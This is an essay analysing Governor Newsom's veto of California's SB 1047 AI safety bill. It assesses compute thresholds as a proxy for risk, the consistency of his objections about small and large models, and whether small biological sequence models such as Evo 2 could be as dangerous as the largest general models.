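Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through loss and capability. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text or other data, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to pose greater risk, both because people can misuse them for worse things and because more people will rely on them.

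None of these correlations is perfect, and their weaknesses compound. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would in the simplest case be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler don't give numbers, but they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

The link between compute and loss is the best established. Researchers have found regular mathematical relationships between the two, known as scaling laws. These laws describe past results and may not continue to hold. Better algorithms also shift them, so that less compute is needed to reach the same loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found algorithmic improvements were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, 10^26 operations would achieve in 2027 what took 1.6 × 10^27 in 2024.

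The link between loss and capability is less regular. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. Even so, all-or-nothing scoring may be the relevant measure for a regulator, since a cyberattack that nearly works does no damage. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

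Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 operations did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. But a developer can get the same gain in other ways. GPT-4o scored 48 percent, while OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes was the same model with extra training in reasoning, scored 77 percent at its highest setting. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training. At 12 points for each tenfold increase, a gain of 29 points would normally take about 260 times as much compute. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, and the test measures only some of a model's capabilities. Still, Heim and Koessler had thought improvements after the main training run were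 unlikely to let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and o1 apparently did so on this test.

They had better reason to expect that such improvements would leave the ranking of models mostly intact. Reasoning training works best on a model that is already strong, and Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear where developers spend the most on compute. The ranking is enough for a regulator who wants to examine the most capable models of the day. But a fixed threshold such as SB 1047's 10^26 operations has to correspond to some level of ability, and reasoning training changed that level. The bill's yearly update could have accounted for this, at least for models above the dollar floor.

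The link between capability and risk depends largely on factors outside the model. If defenders use AI to fix software faster than attackers use it to break in, a model that is good at hacking may do little net harm. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well hospitals, utilities and governments cope when something goes wrong. Heim and Koessler add that more capable models may be more accurate and harder to trick, which would reduce accidents, but they say nobody can yet tell whether this outweighs the greater stakes.

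The computer scientist Sara Hooker had concluded from similar weaknesses that compute thresholds were shortsighted. Heim and Koessler thought she had misunderstood what the thresholds were for.

### A filter and then a test

They argue that the threshold should only be an initial filter. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The safeguards required by law would then depend on the test results. They reason that a crude measure should trigger only inexpensive, provisional duties, and that expensive or permanent ones should require a better measure. If a model turns out to be harmless, notifying the government about it will have cost less than keeping it off the market.

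Other regulators also use thresholds to decide which risks need closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more closely only if it does. In the EU, an online platform has to assess its risks to society once it has 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

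Heim and Koessler rate training compute only "medium" for its correlation with risk, but high for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion, outside verification and correlation with cost. On the two criteria that matter most here, they rate direct estimates of risk high for correlation with risk but low for ease of measurement. Measures that are harder to apply, including capability tests, should come after compute has been used to filter models.

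They allow two exceptions. The law can require a few precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting a model from theft, if the developer can drop them once the model turns out to be safe. Stricter duties can also be acceptable if the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. The second exception lends SB 1047 considerable support, since the bill's threshold was above every model officially reported at the time.

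Heim and Koessler also concede much of what Newsom said. Some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and their abilities depend much more on the quality of the data, so Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits these tools. Preventing discrimination in hiring, education or public services requires rules about those applications. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with any general-purpose model, whatever its size. They think most requirements in a full set of AI laws should have nothing to do with compute.

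But this supports Newsom's objection only if SB 1047 was meant to be California's full set of AI rules, and it was not. The bill stated that its duties were in addition to those in other laws. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. California was already writing rules about particular harms, and SB 1047 would have added a law about catastrophic ones, so leaving out other harms was not a defect in the bill.

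*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, says that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as an initial filter. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position.

### Dangers that have not appeared yet

In the month after the veto, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, responded to Newsom's message by arguing that he had overlooked the kind of risk that thresholds are for. It said that SB 1047 and the executive order were about "anticipated" risks from abilities that AI models did not yet have but might soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon or making catastrophic cyberattacks possible. Transformer thought that chatbots at the time offered little more help with such things than a Google search.

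Even before any product causes a risk, a regulator can guess where it will appear first. The most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and the leading companies were planning to train larger ones. Models also tended to arrive in waves of similar size and ability, such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1. Transformer therefore suggested placing the threshold between waves, above GPT-4 and below its successor. The government would test every model in the new wave and raise the threshold if it found nothing dangerous. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was in about the right place for this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts that figure at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

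Transformer also objected to the cost of Newsom's approach, which was to evaluate actual risks regardless of a model's size. Taken literally, this means testing every model, and tests for dangerous abilities are slow and too expensive for many startups, though large companies could afford them. Most of the tests would also be a waste of time, because most models are nowhere near dangerous. By Epoch AI's count, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 operations by May 2025, while only a few had passed 10^26.

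This is a strong reply to what Newsom wrote, though perhaps not to what he meant. He did not propose testing every model, and legislators could choose which models to test by some other criterion. Transformer considered a few criteria, such as the number of users, and objected that many of them are known only after release.

Transformer also addressed two ways models might escape the threshold. A company might hide a training run by spreading it over many places, but Transformer thought a firm was unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Models like o1 might also become more capable without much more training compute. The law could then count other kinds of compute, or also cover models that perform as well as those above the threshold, as earlier versions of SB 1047 did. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge" but recommended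 it.

Transformer's argument is about where a danger first appears, and it openly left aside what to do afterwards. Suppose a very large model is found to be able to help an amateur make a weapon, and two years later a much cheaper model can do the same. The threshold would have given everyone two years' warning, which is valuable, but it would have done nothing about the cheaper model, which SB 1047's dollar floor might well have exempted. Transformer's case therefore supports using a threshold to discover new dangers more than it supports a law that relies on the same threshold to contain them.

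### How far SB 1047 was a filter

SB 1047 required more than notification and testing. A developer also had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care. The bill's supporters sometimes made it sound lighter than it was. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That describes the bill's form well enough, but it leaves out the standard the policy had to meet.

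The table compares the bill's duties with Heim and Koessler's standard. All the duties applied only above the threshold, so the comparison depends on whether size alone determined what the developer had to do.

| Duty in the text reproduced by AGORA | What settled how much the developer had to do | Does it fit the filter standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol, test before release, report incidents | Mostly size | Yes |
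| Hire an outside auditor and file a signed statement of compliance every year | Size | Partly: it is scrutiny, but a model shown to be safe could not escape it |
| Be able to shut the model down | Size | No, because the developer could not drop it later |
| Protect the model from theft and misuse | Size, then the risks of the model | Mostly |
| Add safeguards before release | Size, then the assessed risk | Yes |
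| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Size, then the assessed risk | Yes in form, though it relies on a difficult judgment |

For the decisions that mattered most to developers, the bill therefore used the threshold as a filter to select models for testing. Crossing 10^26 operations did not bar a developer from releasing a model or by itself determine which safeguards the model needed. If tests found nothing alarming, the developer could have released the model with modest safeguards. The protections against theft also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", so they could have been lighter for a harmless model.

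The shutdown requirement departs most clearly from the filter's purpose, which is to trigger closer scrutiny. Before training began, every developer of a covered model would have needed the ability to shut it down, however harmless the model later proved. The audits are less of a departure than they may seem, because they are a form of closer scrutiny and would probably have cost little compared with the more than $100 million spent on training. But they would have continued every year whatever the auditor found. Size also affected the penalties. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in compute costs, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, apart from any damages.

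SB 1047's ban on release depended on whether the risk was "unreasonable", which is closer to what people worry about than any count of operations. But Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates too immature to settle such decisions, and would use them only to inform the choice of safeguards. They would have preferred defined levels of capability, which SB 1047 did not set. The bill left the judgment to developers, with an auditor checking their compliance and the Attorney General able to sue. Newsom asked for a law that evaluated actual risks, but the bill's rule on release arguably relied on such evaluation more than the methods of 2024 could support.

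Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model crosses the compute threshold can present evidence that the model does not pose systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. SB 1047 had no such exemption for individual models. The state agency could raise the compute threshold for everyone, but it could not exempt one developer whose large model had turned out to be harmless. An amendment could have added an exemption without changing the threshold, making the threshold closer to a pure filter, but Newsom did not ask for one.

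## Whether the two complaints contradict each other

Many of SB 1047's supporters thought Newsom could not sensibly complain both that the threshold missed dangerous small models and that it burdened harmless uses of large ones. The statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener includes the remark that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", along with another, "that the risks are urgent but we must move with caution". Even a neutral news summary, JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), sounded contradictory. It reported that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad" and, one paragraph later, "overly sweeping".

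### The critics and the few defenders

Mowshowitz was blunter than Wiener. On thezvi, he called it "Obvious Nonsense" to reject safety rules for large models because they leave out small ones. He was sure that a lower threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign.

He also collected reactions from social media. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether "one single person in the state of California" believed that the bill's narrowness was Newsom's real reason. She added that there are good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for startups. The AI researcher Michael Cohen pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any stage that the bill didn't go far enough, or started with rules for the biggest models and widened them later. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that Newsom treated the exemption for small models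 as a fault in his message, although the bill's drafters had meant it to protect small companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia".

The economist Samuel Hammond read the veto message literally and concluded that Newsom wanted a law that "covers *all* AI models, big and small". He predicted that opponents of SB 1047 would regret rejecting the narrower bill.

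Scott Alexander, who had supported the bill, made the broadest version of the charge on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He put the constituency for rejecting SB 1047 because it was too lenient on small models at "zero", since opponents had feared that the bill would crush small developers and had demanded guarantees that it would reach only big companies, which supporters had gladly given. At least one opponent more or less agreed with him. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* responded to the passage on small models with "I… don't think that was the main problem of the bill, dude", though it called the passage on adaptability and basic functions more sensible.

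Newsom's argument had little support. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Ashwinee Panda, who called the point about small models "remarkably prescient" because distillation would spread dangerous abilities to them. But Panda was defending Newsom's forecast, and someone can accept the forecast and still think he should have signed the bill. Most people who welcomed the veto had their own reasons. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng celebrates the veto for sparing open-source AI. Greenhut, in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, tells readers to be relieved "Whatever Newsom's reasoning", without endorsing that reasoning.

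Mowshowitz, Piper and Alexander all suspected that Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext and that he vetoed the bill because of lobbying or political calculation. They may be right, but his motive doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

### How one threshold can err both ways

The two complaints are logically consistent. A rule is under-inclusive if it misses cases it should catch and over-inclusive if it catches cases it should leave alone, and a rule that relies on an imperfect proxy will usually be both. For example, if 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and 20 models exceed a size threshold, 8 of them dangerous, then the threshold misses 2 dangerous models and catches 12 that are not dangerous.

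| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Newsom's two complaints are consistent because they are about different models. The threshold misses 2 dangerous models and burdens 12 harmless ones. He would have contradicted himself if he had said that the same model should be both covered and exempt.

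The critics still had a point, because no change to the threshold would satisfy both complaints. Suppose the state lowers the threshold until it covers 40 models, including all 10 dangerous ones. The law then burdens 30 harmless models. If the state instead raises the threshold until it covers only 10 models, 5 of them dangerous, the law burdens only 5 harmless models but misses 5 dangerous ones. Anyone who makes both complaints therefore has to want a different measure.

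That is probably what Newsom meant, since his message contrasted cost and computation with "the system's actual risks". Sympathetic readers understood him that way. The law firm Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) summarized his concern as compliance burdens "untethered to specific, articulated risks". The newsletter Strange Loop Canon thought he was worried about regulating general capabilities instead of usage. On these readings, the two complaints are consistent because both result from the same fault.

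But the alternative measure will also make both kinds of mistake. The EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out some tools whose errors could disrupt the power supply, and the EU has already had to narrow a definition that covered too much. To show that the threshold was the wrong test, Newsom needed another test that made fewer or less serious mistakes, but he only outlined one.

### Whether missing two is a reason to veto

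A bigger difficulty is that the small-model complaint seems to support extending the bill rather than vetoing it. The bill would leave 2 of the 10 dangerous models uncovered, while a veto leaves all 10 uncovered.

A little algebra makes this plainer. Let *b* be the value of the harm that the law prevents, on average, by covering one dangerous model, and let *c* be the cost of covering any model, dangerous or not. The law is worth having if

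8*b* > 20*c*.

Signing the bill would change nothing for the 2 models it misses, but it would regulate the 12 harmless models among the 20 it covers. So the basic-functions complaint can count directly against signing, while the small-model complaint can't.

Newsom's defenders can reply that the bill imposed too great a burden for the protection it offered. A buyer may reasonably turn down a burglar alarm because it is expensive and leaves the back door unprotected. In this argument the missed models matter, since the law prevents 8*b* of harm when a complete one would prevent 10*b*. Newsom's message partly supports this reading. He mentions California's "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies" and ends by warning about thwarting the technology's promise.

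This reply makes sense of the veto, but it is hard to reconcile with any wish for wider coverage. Suppose *c* is half of *b*. The 20-model law then costs 10*b* and prevents 8*b* of harm, a net loss of 2*b*, so a governor should veto it. The 40-model law catches every dangerous model, but it costs 20*b* and prevents 10*b* of harm, a net loss of 10*b*. In this example, anyone who rejects the narrow law as too expensive should reject the wide one more firmly, unless the state can find the 2 missing models without covering 18 more harmless ones. Mowshowitz similarly suspected that Newsom would have been even readier to veto a more comprehensive bill.

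Nobody in this debate had a good figure for *c*. Greenhut quotes a letter in which technology groups called the catastrophes the bill addressed "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real", but the quoted passage includes no estimate of the damage. Newsom also could not have adopted the groups' whole argument, because if disasters caused by large models are only theoretical, it is odd to fault a law for failing to prevent disasters caused by small ones.

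Mowshowitz tried to estimate the cost from share prices. On 17 September, after some discouraging remarks by Newsom, the bill's odds on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent, but Mowshowitz saw no sign of this in the big AI companies' share prices. He saw no major movement on the first trading day after the veto either. He argued that if investors had expected the bill to seriously damage AI development, at least Nvidia's shares should have risen. This is some evidence against a very large cost. Share prices would not reveal a moderate cost, because the shares of such huge companies move for many reasons, and they cannot measure losses to people who use freely available models and have no shares to trade.

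### The "chilling effect"

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference. He said that the state had been working on rules to support "risk-taking, but not recklessness", and that SB 1047 made this hard because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Lazzaro (2024) gives his remarks at length in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge*.

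He also had competition in mind. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). But the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he said he also felt "a deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the more extreme concerns.

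In this debate, open-source AI mostly means open-weight models. A few large companies such as Meta publish them, but so do a great many small firms, academics and hobbyists, nearly all of whose models fell far below SB 1047's threshold. Extending the bill's duties to small models would have subjected these developers to it, so a governor who worried about discouraging open source had reason to see the exemption for small models as a merit. Twelve days later Newsom listed it as a fault. Mowshowitz found the reversal baffling, since the governor had warned about the effect on "the little guy" and was now complaining that the rules did not apply to the little guy.

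The two remarks can be reconciled. In Understanding AI, Lee describes a fear that companies like Meta would stop releasing their largest models as open source. Small developers would then have lost the models they build on, even though the bill exempted their own. If this was the chilling effect Newsom feared, the size threshold did little to prevent it. A law aimed at uses would remove the problem by placing the duties on whoever deploys a model instead of whoever publishes it.

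This is the best reconciliation available, but it doesn't address the most dangerous small models. Alexander heard a similar reading from one of his sources and gave much the same answer as Mowshowitz, that al-Qaeda is unlikely to comply with California regulations if it fine-tunes Meta's model for terrorism. The problem is just as bad when the model is small. To address a small open-weight model that could help a terrorist, the state would probably have to impose a duty on its developer before publication, which is the kind of duty that discourages open-source development.

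A governor could reduce the conflict by making the duties for small developers very light, perhaps a single test for dangerous biological knowledge, but Newsom suggested nothing like this.

### What a false sense of security would require

Newsom's warning about a false sense of security was his only argument that made the models the bill missed a reason for a veto. If people relaxed because of the law, those models might do more damage than they would with no law.

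In the algebra, this adds a new cost. Let *f* be the extra harm that complacency causes for each dangerous model the law misses. Signing is now worthwhile if

8*b* > 20*c* + 2*f*.

If compliance costs nothing, false security is the only objection. The veto is then right only if *f* is more than four times *b*, meaning that complacency adds over four times as much harm for each missed model as the law prevents for each covered one. The factor of four comes from invented numbers. If the law instead missed 8 dangerous models and caught 2, *f* would only have to exceed a quarter of *b*. The strength of this argument therefore depends on the evidence that small models are a large part of the danger.

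It also depends on people's behaviour, because a mistaken belief about what the law covers leads to harm only if someone acts on it by dropping a precaution that would have prevented that harm.

Health researchers have studied a closely related idea, which they call risk compensation. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* recounts that some people worried early in the pandemic that masks would give wearers a false sense of security and make them careless about washing their hands and keeping their distance. The idea goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more aggressively. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on drugs that prevent HIV infection, later research proved Peltzman's results wrong. The effect can still occur on a smaller scale. The full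 title of *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes risk compensation as "at best partial", meaning that standing closer cancelled only some of the mask's benefit.

*Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* offers the most useful comparison. It uses mathematical models to examine what would happen if circumcision, which lowers a man's risk of catching HIV, also made people less careful. In those models, a circumcision programme lost little of its benefit to the population if only circumcised men and their partners took more risks, but a great deal if everyone did, including uncircumcised men. Under SB 1047, complacency about the covered models would likewise do less damage than new carelessness about models outside the law, because developers of the covered models would still have had to test and secure them.

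It is unclear who would become careless. Hospitals, power companies and firms that sell DNA to laboratories have their own reasons to guard against attacks, and they would be unlikely to drop their defences just because California had started auditing a few AI developers. This evidence is all about how people look after their own health, so it may be a poor guide to how institutions behave.

A political version of the worry is more believable. Legislators might decide that they had dealt with dangerous AI and move on, and voters might let them. But Newsom was well placed to prevent that. He could have signed the bill while publicly stating that small models remained uncovered and asking for a second law. He had also just signed more than a dozen bills on particular AI risks, none of which covered the whole subject, and he evidently did not expect any of them to make the public complacent.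 A veto message that promises "proactive guardrails" later might also reassure people, even though no law would be in place.

### What the governor could have changed

The California Constitution does not let a governor add to a bill, which is a problem for Cohen's suggestion that Newsom could have widened SB 1047. A governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned, and the only parts he can cut are items of spending. Pew lists six states, including Illinois and New Jersey, whose governors can send any kind of bill back with amendments, but California is not one of them.

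The legislative calendar further limited Newsom's options. In an even-numbered year, the Legislature may pass only urgency measures and a few other exceptions after 31 August, and it had passed SB 1047 in the last days of that month. Newsom then had until 30 September to decide. He could have called a special session, but the California State Assembly's *Article IV* reserves those for "extraordinary occasions". By the time the bill reached him, he could realistically only accept or reject it as written.

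Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office as the bill moved through the two houses, while he was making significant changes in response to other people's criticism. If he is right, Newsom had months to ask that the bill cover small models. The alternative test in earlier versions of the bill could have covered some of them.

Newsom could also have signed SB 1047 and fixed it afterwards, as he had done a year earlier with SB 253, which makes large companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. In his signing message, Newsom (2023) called its deadlines "likely infeasible", worried about the cost to business, and told his administration to work out changes with the Legislature.

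According to the law firm Pillsbury, Newsom proposed two-year extensions in the summer of 2024. Senate Democrats rejected them and passed a bill that gave only the state regulator an extra six months. Newsom signed it on 27 September, two days before he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, was one of the senators who led the resistance.

So Newsom had a recent reason to doubt that he could sign one of Wiener's bills and fix it later. But the climate episode was about relaxing a law. It suggests that Wiener might have resisted an exemption for harmless large models, which would have answered the basic-functions complaint. Wiener had started with a broader bill, so the episode gives no reason to think he would have resisted extending the law to dangerous smaller models. Signing the bill and then amending it therefore looks like a workable way to address the small-model complaint.

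A final defense of Newsom is that he promised a better bill. Alexander thought Newsom "obviously has no plan" for a stricter bill covering small models. Ball believed Newsom did intend to regulate AI further, and in Hyperdimensional he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. A promised bill can justify a veto only if signing SB 1047 would have blocked or delayed it. The Legislature's next session began on 2 December 2024, and legislators could have introduced a broader bill then whether or not SB 1047 was already law. A rule may be harder to replace once companies and officials have built their routines around it, which would be a respectable reason for waiting, but Newsom did not give that reason.

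### Two meanings of "risk"

The two complaints are consistent in the 100-model table because the table uses a single measure of danger, but it is unclear whether Newsom's message does too.

When Newsom warned about small models, he compared them with the models SB 1047 targeted, which might help kill many people or cripple infrastructure. His criteria were different when he complained that the bill regulated basic functions: "high-risk environments", "critical decision-making" and "sensitive data". The law firm Covington & Burling thought this language echoed Colorado's AI law. In this second complaint, "risk" mostly means the risk of treating individuals unfairly or exposing their private information. Critical infrastructure could fall under either meaning, which may be part of why the change in meaning is easy to miss.

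The switch can make a rule look worse than it is. Suppose that 30 of the 100 models help decide who gets jobs, loans or medical care, and that 5 of those 30 are above the threshold. By that standard, the threshold misses 25 risky models and burdens 15 that do nothing important. But 8 of the 20 large models could help cause a catastrophe. Since only 5 large models help make important decisions, at least 3 of those 8 must be among the 15 "basic" models, and the law was written to catch them. One of them might be a model that answers customers' questions about refunds.

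Newsom could have avoided this by using "risk" in only one sense. If it means catastrophe, the small-model complaint is relevant, and the basic-functions complaint applies only to the 12 large models that could not cause one. That narrower complaint is a fair objection to a size threshold, but it doesn't depend on whether a model is currently doing something basic. If "risk" means harm to individuals, small models clearly matter, since a cheap program can reject job applicants as unfairly as an expensive one. But then Newsom is faulting SB 1047 for not doing what an anti-discrimination or privacy law does, though nobody had proposed it for that purpose.

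## Whether small specialized models can be as dangerous

AI models trained on protein and DNA sequences are the best candidates for the "smaller, specialized" models that Newsom thought might be as dangerous as the largest ones. Researchers train these biological models with a small fraction of the compute in SB 1047's threshold, and some of them might help a skilled person make a biological weapon.

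### What biological models do

A DNA model learns by predicting which of four chemical letters comes next in a genetic sequence, much as the model behind a chatbot learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organization, and its partners released a DNA model called Evo 2 in February 2025, after training it on 9.3 trillion letters from across the living world. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the model can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, including mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer, without any training for that task. It can also continue a genome when given the start, and has produced sequences as long as the genome of a very simple bacterium. The researchers checked these sequences with software and did not try to grow anything from them.

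Protein models such as ESM3 do similar work with the amino acid chains that make up proteins. Narrower tools predict a single property. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein folds into.

EDEN, from the company Basecamp Research and the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the larger models of 2026. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) used it to design enzymes that insert DNA at chosen places in the human genome, and half of those they tested in human cells were active. They also designed 33 small antibacterial proteins with it, and 32 worked in the laboratory. None of these is a medicine yet, but the results show that such a model can propose biological parts that work.

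The table gives the training compute of four leading models. The figure for EDEN comes from Munsamy and colleagues, and the others are estimates by Brixi and colleagues.

| Model | Trained on | Training compute (operations) | Fraction of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 1/44 |
| EDEN | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 | 1/51 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1/93 |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 1/167 |

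These models are small only compared with the largest ones. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, which would not have been considered small a few years ago. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) also defines small models relatively, as those that need too little compute to fall under rules aimed at the biggest developers.

All four models also fall far below the bill's $100 million cost threshold. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, Evo 2's training compute would cost about $1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* suggests a higher price, in the "high millions" of dollars for 10^24 operations, which is still well below the threshold.

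Biological models might eventually reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein and DNA language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. Starting from Evo 2, the central rate would bring them to the threshold in early 2028. Growth has been slower so far, since EDEN came out about a year after Evo 2 and used slightly less compute.

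### The lower threshold for biology

The federal government had already tried to deal with this problem through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and what they found when they tested the models for dangerous abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

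All four models in the table are above 10^23, by factors of 6 to 22. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* had already reported xTrimo at six times the threshold while the order was in force. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the biological threshold. The alternative test in earlier versions of the bill probably would not have covered such models, because it was meant for models with abilities similar to those of the largest ones, and a DNA model can do almost nothing that a chatbot can.

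So a legislature that favors size thresholds can set more than one. It is less clear whether 10^23 was a sensible number. Heim and Koessler said that a threshold for a particular field makes sense only if more compute reliably brings more risk in that field, and if the threshold doesn't cover an unmanageable number of developers. They thought thresholds were more promising for large language models of proteins and DNA, such as ESM3, than for narrow tools like AlphaFold, but that the research on scaling was thin for both.

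Newer research is mixed. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that a newer family of protein models captures predictably more about protein structure as training compute increases. But training data also matters. Munsamy and colleagues at Basecamp Research trained models of three sizes on equal amounts of DNA from two collections, the company's own and part of the one used for Evo 2. The models improved faster with added compute on the company's data. Basecamp has a commercial interest in that result, though Epoch AI also thinks that data limits biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

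Evo 2 is probably the clearest case of training compute being a poor guide to danger. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Brixi and colleagues found that the model's predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. If the developers had included those genomes, the model could have been considerably more worrying with the same 2.25 × 10^24 operations of training. A threshold of 10^23 operations would treat both versions the same.

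A low threshold makes the condition about the number of developers harder to meet. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that many research groups in many countries build biological tools, while only a handful of companies build the leading chatbots. Epoch AI counted 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. A threshold of 10^23 would be workable because it would cover only a few of these, but it would miss many of the narrow tools. The leading narrow tools for proteins use about a tenth of the compute of the leading protein language models, according to Epoch AI, and they are often better at their particular jobs. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, cites a comparison in which specialized models beat general DNA models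 at predicting gene activity and finding the mutations that change it. A threshold low enough to cover such tools would also cover many university laboratories.

### How much danger they add

The research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the most systematic attempt to rank biological tools by danger. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They examined 57 leading tools closely and scored each for abilities relevant to misuse and for how mature and available it was.

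Thirteen of the 57 AI biological tools received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern, and another 15 received "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case assessment. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that several of the Red tools can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. More than 60 percent of the Red tools are open source, according to Zakaria, who also notes that many biological tools need only modest compute.

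These ratings are good evidence that low-compute models can have abilities a government should care about, but weaker evidence about how likely an attack is. The index scores a tool's abilities and availability, not how much it would help an actual attacker. It also doesn't rank the tools against the largest general models, so it can't support Newsom's claim that smaller models may be "equally or even more dangerous".

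Sceptics of the danger from small specialized models have had a reasonable case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published research a few months after the veto and concluded that neither language models nor biological tools then posed an immediate risk. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) judged that biological models had only a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. NTI reported in May 2026 that the experts it interviewed described the recent period as one of refinement, and that biological models still struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, or anything else that differed much from their training data.

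Someone also has to make and test whatever a tool designs, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this practical work the hard part of making a biological weapon. NTI sees a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what happens in a laboratory. Automated laboratories have narrowed that gap a little. In one collaboration, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments at a laboratory operated by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. But NTI's experts say such laboratories mostly automate particular workflows and can't yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher can. They expect that within two to five years, systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous loop could remove much of the need for laboratory expertise.

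Leaving dangerous data out of training also helps, but less than Evo 2's test results might suggest. The Arc Institute published the model's weights, and Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task might get around this precaution. Few developers take even this step. In Epoch AI's database, only 1.4 percent of biological models other than the large general ones have any documented safeguard, compared with 95 percent of the leading general models. About 2.5 percent of all the models, or roughly 30, had a documented risk assessment before release, and most of those were general models. Many of the rest are probably harmless, so a missing safeguard is not necessarily a failure. Still, it would be better if someone had assessed the risks of any tool that RAND would rate Red.

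### Whether general models are the larger concern

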